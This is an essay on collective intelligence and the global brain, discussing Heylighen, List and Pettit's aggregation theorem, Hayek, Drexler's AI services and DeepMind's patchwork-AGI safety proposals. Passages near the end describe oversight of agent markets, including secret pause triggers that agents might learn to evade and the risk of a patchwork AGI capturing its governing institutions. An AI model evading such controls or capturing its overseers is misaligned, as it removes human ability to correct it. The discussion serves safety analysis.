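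Search engines are an awkward example for Heylighen. A company that ranks the news for billions of people has some of the power of Goertzel's vocabulary servers, since it can influence what people do without giving them orders. He recognised part of this difficulty elsewhere in the interview, where he called commercial secrecy a major obstacle to a true global brain because outsiders can't tell whether Google or Amazon has ranked something highly for money. He wanted more openness, with Wikipedia as the model. That would make manipulation easier to detect, but even an honest and open ranking could have enormous influence if everybody used it.

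Ten years later, Heylighen had accepted the idea of a global workspace, but not of an AGI to run it. In *Noospheric Consciousness*, Beigi and Heylighen (2021) identify the workspace with the noosphere, by which they mean the ideas that people are actively circulating and discussing, mainly on the web. If people pass an idea on and elaborate it often enough, it reaches "ignition" and spreads around the world for a while. When they wrote, COVID-19 had reached ignition but tuberculosis had not. Anyone could look up how to treat tuberculosis, but global society was not discussing it. They compare such knowledge to the subconscious.

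In this account, the global brain has most of what Goertzel wanted from a workspace, and people can already observe the process working. But people pass on what they find new or alarming, which is only loosely related to what most needs their attention. A problem can therefore drop out of the conversation long before anyone has solved it, as has happened with tuberculosis, which still kills more than a million people a year. An AGI might choose subjects better, though it might also have its own reasons for preferring some to others.

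### Where the knowledge is

Heylighen preferred the internet's knowledge to any localised AGI because of the theory of situated and embodied cognition, which holds that real intelligence develops only through constant interaction with a complex environment. The more information flows between a system and its surroundings, the more problems it can solve. He thought the only practical way to maximise this flow was to use everybody with a smartphone, plus sensors and devices in the environment. An intelligent system would have to extend its "feelers" into every branch of the global brain. He saw the choice between running it on a modest number of computers and running it across the whole internet as merely a question of hardware.

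Large language models support Heylighen's argument in one way, because their abilities come from an immense quantity of human writing. But a company can now put much of the knowledge in that writing into a single model, which can then answer questions without consulting the web or the people who wrote it. His argument is therefore weaker against an AGI that already contains most of this knowledge than against one that has to look everything up.

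Heylighen (2026) has since updated the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, attributing the recent jump in AI to knowledge that billions of people accumulated over millennia. Now that the models have absorbed most of it, he expects further training on the same material to bring diminishing returns. He thinks new knowledge requires people to interact with the world, using AI and instruments such as satellites and microscopes, and that no AI could do this alone. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance at proving theorems, coding and chess, but cites Kirgis and colleagues (2026) as early evidence that AI agents still do much worse than people on open-ended research questions.

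Theorems are a large exception, since a proof is new knowledge and a model can find one without observing anything. For most other subjects, Heylighen is probably right that somebody has to observe the world. For example, a model can't infer from last year's web pages that a bridge closed this morning.

But a system can get its knowledge from everywhere and still make its decisions in one place. A general, for example, learns nearly everything about a battle from scouts but still commands the army. An AGI that gathered information from every part of the global brain could be in much the same position. So Heylighen has a strong case that an AGI would need the rest of the network, at least for now, but this doesn't show that the network should have no centre.

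### Stable states that nobody wants

Heylighen's stronger argument is that nobody could state or compute a goal for the whole. In 2021, Wilson told him that engineers can't optimise a complex system by optimising each part separately. Heylighen agreed, but he objected to optimising the whole instead. That would require a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and he thought the whole was usually much too complex for one.

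He develops this point in his 2026 paper with an example from chess. A player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has no such limit on what can happen next. People cope without a single utility function. For example, a person on a diet eats freely when hungry and remembers the diet when less hungry. Heylighen calls this kind of inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature", because it lets people adapt to different circumstances.

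Chess is a strange example, though, because chess programs have an explicit goal and beat every human player after examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. The size of the search rules out a perfect plan for the world, but it doesn't make an explicit goal useless. A better objection to an explicit goal is that nobody can define a good world as exactly as the rules of chess define checkmate.

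Heylighen's alternative is local adaptation. Each agent knows only its surroundings and experiments until it stops getting into trouble with its neighbours. Those neighbours have neighbours too, so he argues that the whole system is adapted once all the agents have adapted to one another. Wilson objected that an ecosystem can be stable without working well, and that bullies dominate some primate societies. In his view, a system works well as a whole only if some process selects its parts for their effects on the whole.

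The chain of neighbours can fail when an action does a little harm to a great many people. Imagine 100 farmers who draw water from the same underground reservoir. Any farmer who pumps extra water grows another £1,000 of crops a year, but lowers the water level and so adds £30 to the pumping costs of every farmer, including himself. He gains £970. If all 100 do it, each gains £1,000, pays an extra £3,000 and ends up £2,000 worse off. But a farmer who stops on his own loses another £970. No farmer does enough harm to any one neighbour to cause a quarrel, so local adaptation doesn't correct the overpumping.

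The overpumping is an implicit goal in the sense that the system tends to return to it. If a farmer's pump breaks down for a year, he has every reason to resume pumping once he fixes it. But all 100 farmers would prefer a different outcome.

In his dialogue with Wilson, Heylighen acknowledged that local adaptation would not always avoid global problems, and said it doesn't work that well for global warming. But he thought people underrate how much goes right, because they easily overlook coordination that works. He mentioned science, which researchers in different countries pursue as a single enterprise. This is a fair point about the average problem, but it is less reassuring if the exceptions include some of the most dangerous problems.

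Work on goals at his research centre, CLEA, makes the worry more serious. According to CLEA's *A Research Story*, the primary goal of all goal-directed systems, including social systems, is to maintain themselves. A global brain that organised itself would presumably also have this goal, which is not the same as serving its members.

Some groups already show the difference. Beigi and Heylighen describe a "closed" collective consciousness, in which a group rejects any information that contradicts its shared story and invents explanations to fill the gaps. They give cults and conspiracy theories as examples. *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021) describes the same condition as an attractor that is too resistant to new information. Such a story can survive for years while making its believers miserable. It may also fail suddenly, as Beigi and Heylighen think happened to the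 Soviet Union when the pressure to change became too great.

### Heylighen's remedies

Heylighen nevertheless expects the global brain to be benevolent. He predicts in *Return to Eden* (2013) that it will aim at "the greatest happiness for the greatest number", and that this is likely within a few decades if present trends continue. The reinforcement of links partly supports this hope, since agents have little reason to keep using a link that doesn't benefit them. But a burglar and a dealer in stolen goods both benefit from their link, and the burglar's victims have no influence on its weight.

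He also suggested to Wilson how a system might leave a bad state. An organisation that can't cope with a disturbance changes into a slightly different one, and keeps changing if that fails too. The old organisation doesn't have to die, just as Belgium doesn't die when its voters elect a different government. This works best when bad states are fragile. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)* notes that the slightest disturbance may make a fragile organisation collapse, and that organisations have to become more resilient to keep pursuing their goals. However, the farmers' overpumping could easily survive droughts, new owners and better pumps. A process that favours resilience will preserve bad arrangements as well as good ones. Much depends on what happens when the goals of different organisations meet, which Busseniers and colleagues left for later work.

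*Return to Eden* does discuss what could go wrong. Heylighen lists four main dangers:

- failures that cascade through a highly connected network;
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality;
- the loss of human abilities through a passive, unnatural way of life;
- a conservative backlash against change that comes too fast.

Heylighen thinks that nobody can predict their exact effects, but that precautions, including a "global immune system", could prevent the worst. The comparison suits his argument because the body's immune system has no central controller. But immune systems sometimes attack their own body, and a system that suppressed conspiracy theories might also suppress an unpopular but true idea.

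Beigi and Heylighen propose a gentler remedy, in which the noosphere becomes aware of how it thinks. People would study how ideas spread and change the process where it works badly. Beigi and Heylighen cite the debate about redesigning social media to reduce fake news and polarisation as an early example. For the farmers, the equivalent would be to publish the water level and how much everyone pumps. This would help them see the problem, but each would still gain by pumping more, so they would also need to agree on a limit and a way to enforce it. Heylighen has never ruled out agreements like this, as his support for the Kyoto protocol in 2001 shows. Such agreements put some control above the individual farmers, but they don't require a central mind.

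The institutions for doing this on a global scale are mostly missing. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) outlines a "distributed governance" that would spread successful experiments, contain failures and break up obsolete institutions, but acknowledges that the mechanisms need much more work.

In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a reply to *Return to Eden*, Goertzel called a benevolent global brain plausible. But he didn't think Heylighen had shown it to be more likely than disasters in which individual AGIs became superintelligent and dominant before a global brain could flourish. Heylighen partly answers this in his 2026 paper, where he argues that today's AI has no drive to dominate because its goals come from its users. He still considers a global brain of people and AI the more likely outcome. Even if he is right that AI has no such drive, people could deliberately put an AI in charge.

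## Pettit and List on how a group becomes one agent

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, and Christian List, a German philosopher in Munich, think a group can have a mind of its own without putting anybody in charge. But they don't expect local adjustments between neighbours to produce such a mind. In Pettit's view, the members have to see what the group as a whole has committed itself to, and correct those commitments when they clash. Their work is mostly about courts, companies and political parties, but it offers a position between Goertzel's and Heylighen's.

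A *group agent* is a group that itself has beliefs and goals and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for any agent. It must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on its surroundings based on both. He thinks that companies and states meet these conditions, but the pedestrians on a street don't. List says that when workers go on strike together, the agents are still the individual workers, so cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. By this standard, most of what Heylighen describes, such as editing Wikipedia, is coordination among many agents.

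### Three judges and a retrial

It is surprisingly hard for a group to have consistent beliefs, even if all its members do. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether to give a man a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced him to confess, and let us say that there are no other grounds. The judges vote as follows:

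| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's votes are consistent. But the court has decided, by two votes to one on each question, that the evidence was fine, the confession was voluntary, and the man should have a retrial anyway.

Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. The court can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. For example, the judges could vote only on the two grounds and then apply the law to the results. The man would then get no retrial, although two of the three judges think he should have one.

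### The impossibility theorem

It is tempting to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule of the same general kind will do. Their theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent questions and a third that combines them, as the retrial question does. A rule takes in all the members' judgments and gives out the group's. The theorem sets three conditions for the rule:

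- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which views. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's judgments would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a question depends only on what the members think about that question, and it depends on this in the same way for every question.

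The group's judgments also have to be rational, which here means *complete* (the group accepts every proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). No rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

The retrial case provides most of the proof. Three propositions each have exactly two supporters: the evidence was admissible, the confession was voluntary, and a retrial is due. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, and the same number has the same effect on every question. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it grants a retrial without any grounds. If it rejects them, completeness makes it accept their opposites, so it finds that both grounds for a retrial hold but refuses to grant one. Both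 results contradict the law, and the argument does not assume majority voting.

Adding judges in pairs extends the proof to any larger odd number. One judge in each pair finds no grounds for a retrial and the other finds both, so each pair adds one supporter to each proposition and the three totals stay equal. With an even number of judges, a tied vote on the retrial is enough for the proof, because "due" and "not due" have equal support, so the court must accept both or neither.

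The theorem guarantees that such a rule will fail for some combinations of views. It does not say how often those combinations will occur.

### What each way out gives up

A group that wants to be sure of avoiding contradictions has to give something up. For the three judges, the main options work out like this:

| Procedure | What it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the grounds and derive the verdict | Systematicity | Neither ground holds, so no retrial |
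| Let C decide everything | Anonymity | Neither ground holds, so no retrial |
| Let A judge the evidence and B the confession | Anonymity and systematicity | Both grounds hold, so a retrial |
| Accept only what all three judges accept | Completeness | No judgment on anything |
| Bring the judges' views closer together before voting | Universal domain | Depends on who changes their mind |

The first procedure, premise-based voting, requires the members to agree on which questions are the premises. This is easy in a court, where the law defines the premises, but List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

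The second makes C a dictator. A central AGI whose judgments automatically became the global brain's would have the same role. List and Pettit also describe a milder version, in which someone decides only when the group's judgments clash, and members can appeal that decision. They think company directors have roughly this kind of authority.

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit discuss dividing the questions among experts, which suits groups whose members know different things. A global brain would surely need to divide many questions this way. But if A is the expert on evidence and B on confessions, the court will accept two grounds that most of its members reject.

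Unanimity keeps a group consistent but often leaves it unable to decide anything. List found that a group voting on $k$ propositions also stays consistent if it accepts only those supported by more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members. With three propositions, fewer than a third of the members can oppose each one the group accepts, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's views are consistent, so the group's are too. With a thousand propositions, each would need more than 99.9% support.

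The last option works if the members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority in an odd-numbered group will then always agree with the person in the middle. The three judges can't line up like this, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends. Discussion might change members' views so that they can line up, but List and Pettit don't think groups can rely on it.

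### "Made, not born"

Although a clerk with a rulebook could carry out most of these procedures, Pettit argued in *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007) that the members need feedback on the attitudes they are creating together, because a group can't count on a fixed rule to keep it rational.

The difficulty is clearest when a group makes decisions over a long period. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose that it has also ruled out borrowing, and that most members want to leave the other spending alone. If earlier decisions always took priority, the party would stay consistent but would have to make cuts that most members oppose. Had the questions come up in a different order, the same members might have protected that spending and given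 up the tax cut. To choose sensibly, somebody has to consider all the commitments together and decide which is least worth keeping.

Pettit contrasts *self-organising* systems with *self-governing* ones. In a self-organising system, the parts respond to their own circumstances, and the whole behaves rationally without any of them attending to it. In a self-governing system, the members keep track of the whole's judgments and deliberately correct them. Much of a person's rationality comes from how the brain evolved, and no neuron has to know what the person believes. Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born" because groups don't get their rationality from evolution in this way, so their members have to create it by reasoning about the group's judgments.

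List and Pettit's "straw vote" shows how this might work. The members vote on a new question and check the result against the group's earlier judgments. If they clash, the members list the changes that would remove the conflict and vote on which to make. The three judges could decide that the evidence was inadmissible after all, that the confession was forced, or that the man shouldn't have a retrial.

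The theorem doesn't prove that a group needs any of this. A computer could choose the consistent set of judgments that overrules the fewest votes. In the retrial case, three sets tie, each overruling four of the nine votes: no retrial, a retrial because of the evidence, and a retrial because of the confession. If the computer picked one at random, the court would be consistent but would have no good reason for its verdict. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) makes the related point that rules which leave no room for reflection can guarantee consistency but not rationality. So Pettit's argument is convincing for groups that need good reasons for which judgments they keep and which they drop, but a group that only needs to avoid contradicting itself could use the computer.

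Flanagan also observes that when the majority views on a real court clash, the judges don't hold a further vote on which view to revise. Even if they did, the vote could produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. Eight billion people are probably even less likely to hold such a vote than three judges who work in the same building.

### Feedback for a whole planet

A global brain would first need a record of its commitments. For most subjects there is nothing to record. If two Wikipedia articles give different dates for the same lighthouse, it would be odd to say that humanity believes both. Treaties, public budgets and technical standards are more like commitments, because people have agreed to act on them.

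Someone or something would then have to find the contradictions. Checking commitments two at a time would miss some of them. In the retrial case, any two of the court's three judgments are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. A thousand commitments can form about 166 million groups of three. If one in a million of these groups were contradictory, there would be about 166 contradictions to settle, not counting any that appear only in larger groups. Software could do much of the searching, but people would have to be willing to change their commitments when it found a contradiction.

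The Paris Agreement on climate change already includes a form of feedback. Every five years, its members compare their combined progress with the agreed temperature limits. In the first of these "global stocktakes", which ended in December 2023, they found that they were not on track. They did not need a central mind to discover this, but each country still sets its own next target, so closing the gap is much harder than detecting it.

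Better feedback would require people's attention as well as computing power, and it would often be too slow for decisions that computers make in milliseconds. A representative sample of a few thousand people could vote on the revisions, but then most members would not be doing the correcting. Whoever chose which contradictions to put to the vote would also have considerable influence, much like Goertzel's vocabulary servers. Keeping the whole consistent would sometimes mean overruling a majority, which on this scale could be several billion people.

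These drawbacks make it hard to justify feedback on everything. Feedback looks much more worthwhile where countries share an atmosphere or a fish stock, because their inconsistent commitments can then defeat each other.

### Members who vote strategically

So far, everybody has voted honestly. Suppose the judges vote on the two grounds and let those votes determine the verdict, but A cares more about getting the man a retrial than about the reasons the court gives. He won't get one if she votes honestly, but if she also votes that the confession was forced, which she doesn't believe, that ground passes by two votes to one and he gets the retrial.

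In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that such tactics give the members control of the group. His main example is a committee that should give an academic a permanent post only if she is good at both research and teaching. One member thinks she is good at both, one only at research, and one only at teaching. Moen compares three procedures: premise-based voting, one that starts from the conclusion, and one that selects the consistent result closest to the votes. The choice of procedure, which was supposed to give the group a mind of its own, makes no difference to the result. Under all three, the academic is refused the post if the members care mostly about the outcome and gets it if they care mostly about the reasons.

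In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them vote to deny it because they oppose the policy that would follow, so the party officially holds a belief that none of its members share.

List and Pettit suggest two remedies for tactical voting. A group can choose a procedure that suits what its members care about, or it can build a culture in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of voting tactically. Moen replies that under the first remedy the members' preferences still determine the result. The second requires members to know what the others really think, and to disapprove of lies that may have given most of them what they wanted.

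Moen accepts that strategic voting leaves the group's judgments consistent, so it threatens the group's honesty and its independence from its members more than its unity. But strategic voting is an awkward problem for Pettit, because feedback could make it worse. Moen's voters can vote tactically because they know how many others will vote each way, and a system that kept everyone informed of the group's emerging judgments would give them some of that information. In a network of billions, one dishonest voter would rarely matter, but an organised bloc or somebody with a million AI agents might.

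### A board that broke all the rules

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, compared List and Pettit's conditions with what happened at the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules for more than a hundred countries. They drew on interviews with 21 people, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. The board had broken every condition, for ordinary reasons.

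Two men picked the first 14 members and looked for people who thought alike, so the board was unlikely to contain every possible combination of views. The members' views also didn't count equally. A forceful group dominated the discussions, partly because many of its opponents were not native English speakers. Some members wrote text that the technical staff were supposed to draft. *A model of the dynamic of subgroup influence on boards* (2022) combines a simulation with evidence from interviews and two of the board's meetings, and finds that five members out of 14 can have disproportionate influence.

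Systematicity also failed. In 1995, the board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards or lose the support of the international stock market regulators. It copied much of an American standard almost word for word, and its members spent little time on the details because they cared more about meeting the deadline.

The theorem is consistent with all this, since it implies that any group must break at least one of the conditions. Alexander and Morley dispute the further claim that a group which breaks systematicity has a mind that nobody can explain by looking at its members. Here, the members' personalities, alliances and deadlines explain what happened rather well.

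The board is also a useful test of feedback. Its "conceptual framework" defined its basic terms and was meant to keep its standards consistent. When critics pointed out that a proposed standard defined "liability" differently from the framework, the board withdrew the proposal but left a very similar definition in force in another standard. So even a small board of specialists, with written commitments and critics to point out a mistake, corrected only part of the problem.

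### Whether the group is really an agent

Some philosophers accept the theorem but deny that it reveals a further agent. Flanagan argues that we can find out what a person thinks by asking, but can find out what a group thinks only by applying a rule, such as majority vote, to its members. If the rule produces a contradiction, he concludes, the group's attitudes really are contradictory, and group agency is not wholly rational. Moen goes further and would leave group agents out of explanations altogether, an argument he continues in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023).

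List replies that social scientists can't do without group agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and many theorists of international relations treat states in a similar way. He argues that if the best explanation of something's behaviour has to describe it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. Pettit (2023) still counts states as group agents. The dispute continues in Spiegel (2026), *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, which contrasts Pettit and List's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on the evolution of human morality.

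List's test is fairly generous, but today's global brain would probably fail it. People can still explain world trade, the spread of news and the growth of Wikipedia by describing what individuals, firms and governments do, without supposing that the whole network wants something. If they came to need that assumption, List's argument would give them some reason to think that the global brain had become an agent, whether or not anyone intended it.

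### Groups as a kind of AI

List suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people instead of electronics as its hardware. Group agents and AI systems both take in information from many sources and need to keep their beliefs reasonably consistent. He expects new technology to blur the boundary between them. A global brain would do so thoroughly, because it would combine people and computers.

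The comparison also raises the question of who is to blame when something goes wrong. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks the law can fill such gaps by holding the company itself responsible, and that it might one day do the same with some AI systems. This would be difficult with a global brain, because there is nobody outside it to fine it the way a court can fine a company.

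List also notes that people are the parts of a group agent, whereas they usually only design an AI and set it going. A committee's judgment can change if enough of its members change their minds, but an AI whose designers change their minds carries on as before until somebody retrains it or switches it off.

Pettit's condition therefore depends on who the members are. A patchwork AGI, in which many limited AI agents together produce general intelligence, could in principle record its own commitments, find contradictions among them and vote on how to remove them. It would be self-governing in Pettit's sense even if no human had a vote.

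## Drexler and others on services and markets without a common goal

A network of AI agents may not need votes, or commitments of its own, to be extremely capable. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that many separate AI services could together do everything people want from an AGI, even at a superhuman level, without behaving like a single agent. Drexler wasn't writing about the global brain, but if he is right, it could become far more intelligent without acquiring a common explicit goal.

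Economists have long made a similar claim about markets.

### Hayek on prices

In the 1940s, economists were arguing about whether governments should plan the economy. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that everyone favoured planning but disagreed about whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should each make their own plans. He thought finding the best plan would be a matter of logic if a planner already had all the relevant information. But the information is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns local circumstances that keep changing.

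His solution was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. As Marginal Revolution University's *Hayek on the Use of Knowledge in Society* explains, people who use tin don't need to know what has disrupted the supply, only that tin now costs more. Suppose a mine sells 100 tonnes a month, at £25,000 a tonne, to a cannery, an electronics factory and a builder of church organs. A landslide cuts its output to 80 tonnes. The cannery can switch some of its cans to aluminium, which is worth doing once tin costs more than £27,000 a tonne, while the other two would keep buying at twice that price. The price therefore rises to about £27,000, the cannery buys 20 tonnes less, and the other two pay a little more, without any of them needing to know about the landslide or each other.

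A planner could have reached the same result by asking every customer how easily it could manage with less tin, but the cannery would have had good reason to exaggerate its needs. An AGI could ask every user of tin in the world within minutes, though it would still have to work out who was exaggerating.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek compares prices with the values that help a person coordinate the parts of a plan. The comparison works for coordination but not for goals, because a person's values are what that person cares about, whereas the price of tin also depends on what buyers can afford. An organ builder who goes bankrupt may want tin as much as ever, but he no longer affects its price. Prices also don't make goals consistent across the whole economy. They coordinate the supply of both cigarettes and the nicotine patches that help people quit smoking.

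### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. In Kaj Sotala's (2020) short definition, a service delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A superhuman translator, for example, might need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but that knowledge doesn't give it plans for the world. Its task is to turn one text into another, and then it stops.

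The services are "comprehensive" because they include the development of new services. If a hospital needs an AI to read an unusual kind of scan, a development service can build one, test it and hand it over. The scan reader would not contain the means to improve itself. AI could speed up AI research in this way without any system rewriting itself.

Larger jobs would need several services. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. One service discusses the requirements with the council, another turns them into a technical specification, and others propose designs and simulate them. Rival services look for faults, and the council chooses. Drexler considers this rivalry one of the main reasons not to treat a set of services as a single agent. A customer who distrusts one service can ask its competitor, which would be pointless if both were the same agent.

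He also expects efficiency to keep services focused on their tasks, because developers will try to remove wasted computing time. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is convincing for a translator but less so for a service that raises money or wins elections, since gaining resources and influence is part of doing those jobs well.

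Drexler concludes that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", because services could do the same work more safely. But he acknowledges that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thinks that somebody will probably build an AGI unless others prevent it, because so many people want to.

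### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that AGI may first arrive as a network of limited agents with different skills and tools, without anyone planning it. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than a particular machine.

Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument is that the best models cost too much for most jobs. Suppose a company answers 100,000 letters a month. A frontier model costs 20p a letter, and a small specialised model costs 1p but can handle only 95% of them. Using the frontier model for every letter costs £20,000, while using it only for the difficult 5% and the small model for the rest costs £1,950. They add that specialised models may still be slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper.

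However, the saving depends on the small model being nearly as reliable as the frontier model. If it makes mistakes in an extra 2% of the easy letters, and each mistake costs £10 to put right, the company loses another £19,000 and would have done better to use the frontier model for everything.

A patchwork also needs a way to send each job to a suitable agent. Drexler suggested describing jobs and services as vectors, or lists of numbers, and matching those that point in similar directions. One common measure is cosine similarity,

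$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

Suppose a job needs three parts reading to four parts coding, so its vector is (3, 4). An agent that can only read, with the vector (5, 0), scores 15/25 = 0.6. An agent that can only code, with the vector (0, 5), scores 20/25 = 0.8 and gets the job. An agent with the right mix, (3, 4), would score 1, but so would an agent with the vector (0.3, 0.4), which is ten times worse at both skills. The score reflects only the mix of skills, so the network also needs some record of how skilled each agent is.

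Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a summary. None of them could have produced the report alone, and they could work together only because they shared a way to exchange requests and results. Tomašev and colleagues think that communication standards for agents may therefore contribute as much to general intelligence as the agents' own skills.

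It might be hard to tell when such a network had become an AGI. A laboratory can test a new model before releasing it, but testing A, B, C and D separately would not reveal that they could write the report together. Testing every possible team is impractical, since 1,000 agents can form about 41 billion teams of four. The network's abilities might grow slowly, or a better orchestrator might suddenly make existing agents far more useful. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for networks that routinely solve problems that no single member could solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Such a global brain could include people who did narrow or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives.

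Whether a patchwork AGI has a common goal depends on how its agents organise themselves. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both markets and group agents in List and Pettit's sense, such as fully automated companies. The four agents writing the financial report have an explicit common goal, because A uses it to divide the work, but a million such teams writing reports for rival investors have no goal in common.

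### Rules for a market of agents

A market with no common goal can still do a lot of harm. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade inside a controlled environment, with four layers of protection in case any one of them fails:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Limited access to the outside world, charges for harm to others, automatic pauses |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent |
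| Monitoring | Human overseers who can intervene, searches for powerful new groups of agents |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, measures against monopoly |

The charges are the most direct answer to the problem with Heylighen's local adaptation, in which 100 farmers drain a shared reservoir. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax. A farmer who pumps extra water costs each of the other 99 farmers £30, so his tax would be £2,970. This would turn his £970 gain into a £2,000 loss, so he would stop. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar charge for a database that many agents share. An agent that filled it with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because everyone else would have to search through more useless entries.

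The rules would also give every agent a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. An agent might have to deposit a bond before taking on a risky job, and would lose it if an independent AI judge found the agent malicious or negligent. Because safety checks cost money, careless agents could undercut careful ones, so the market would have safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Automatic pauses would stop sudden cascades of trading. Clever agents might learn to stay just below the level that triggers a pause, so overseers would keep some triggers secret.

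Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may be easier to govern visible transactions between agents than the hidden reasoning of a single AGI. That seems plausible for a market that works as they describe, but they acknowledge that much of what it needs doesn't exist yet. The market would also need some central institutions to keep the register of agents, set the charges and decide when to stop trading. These institutions would control the market without competing in it. But the more they can decide, the more reason others have to bribe them, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture them.

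### Whether an orchestrator brings the centre back

The financial report depended on Agent A, which looks rather like a small version of Goertzel's central AGI. Tomašev and colleagues call it "not inconceivable" that a patchwork AGI could emerge without a central orchestrator, and they cite AgentNet, an experimental system, as support.

In the system that Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, describe, every agent has both a router, which decides what to do with a job, and an executor, which does the work. An agent can complete a job, pass it on, or split it and pass on the parts it can't do. The links between agents have weights, much as in Heylighen's model of the global brain. After each job, the weight $w$ of a link becomes

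$$w_{\text{new}} = \alpha w + (1-\alpha)S,$$

where $S$ measures how successful the exchange was and $\alpha$ determines how much the past counts. The system removes links whose weight falls too low. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the cut-off is 0.2, a link that starts at 0.5 will disappear after nine complete failures in a row.

In one of the published examples, five agents, none of them in charge, work out which of two absurd phrases has its adjectives in the right order. Agents 0, 1 and 2 only forward the question, each to the next agent. Agent 3 finds that "old-fashioned circular green cardboard exercise computer" is correct, and Agent 4 confirms it.

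AgentNet has no orchestrator, but it keeps some central functions. The system chooses the first agent for each job by comparing the job with every agent's abilities, which requires a directory describing them all. Later agents also use these descriptions when they pass work on. The jobs and the scoring function that the network is built to maximise both come from outside. Yang and colleagues tested AgentNet mainly with teams of three or five agents. Their results are therefore decent evidence that agents can share out work without an orchestrator, but weak evidence that general intelligence would emerge from a large network that nobody had given a task.

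The theoretical case for specialists also leaves a lot to the router. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system of specialised agents can learn from far fewer examples than a single model. Covering a line with examples at a given spacing might take 10 of them, but a square would take 100 and a cube 1,000. If describing all tasks together takes $D$ dimensions, while none of the $K$ separate tasks needs more than $d$, then with $N$ examples the errors are roughly

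$$E_{\text{single}} \approx N^{-1/D} \quad\text{and}\quad E_{\text{specialists}} \approx K\,N^{-1/d},$$

ignoring constants. Suppose $D$ is 20, $d$ is 5 and $K$ is 10. With a million examples, the single model does slightly better, with an error of 0.50 against 0.63. With ten billion, the specialists do much better, with 0.10 against 0.32.

This calculation assumes that the router almost never sends a job to the wrong specialist, and that the single model can't learn that the tasks are separate. But real models can learn a similar division of labour internally. Drexler mentions a translation model with thousands of small "experts" inside it, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

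The network as a whole may not need an orchestrator, even if most jobs do. A city has hundreds of building sites, each with its own manager, and nobody manages them all. Similarly, Agent A directs the work on one report, and another agent can direct the next. The network would have a centre again if a single orchestrator handled most of the work, as one search engine can handle most searches. Tomašev and colleagues worry that owners of better orchestrators will gain disproportionate economic advantages, which is partly why they want measures against monopoly.

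### Whether tools become agents

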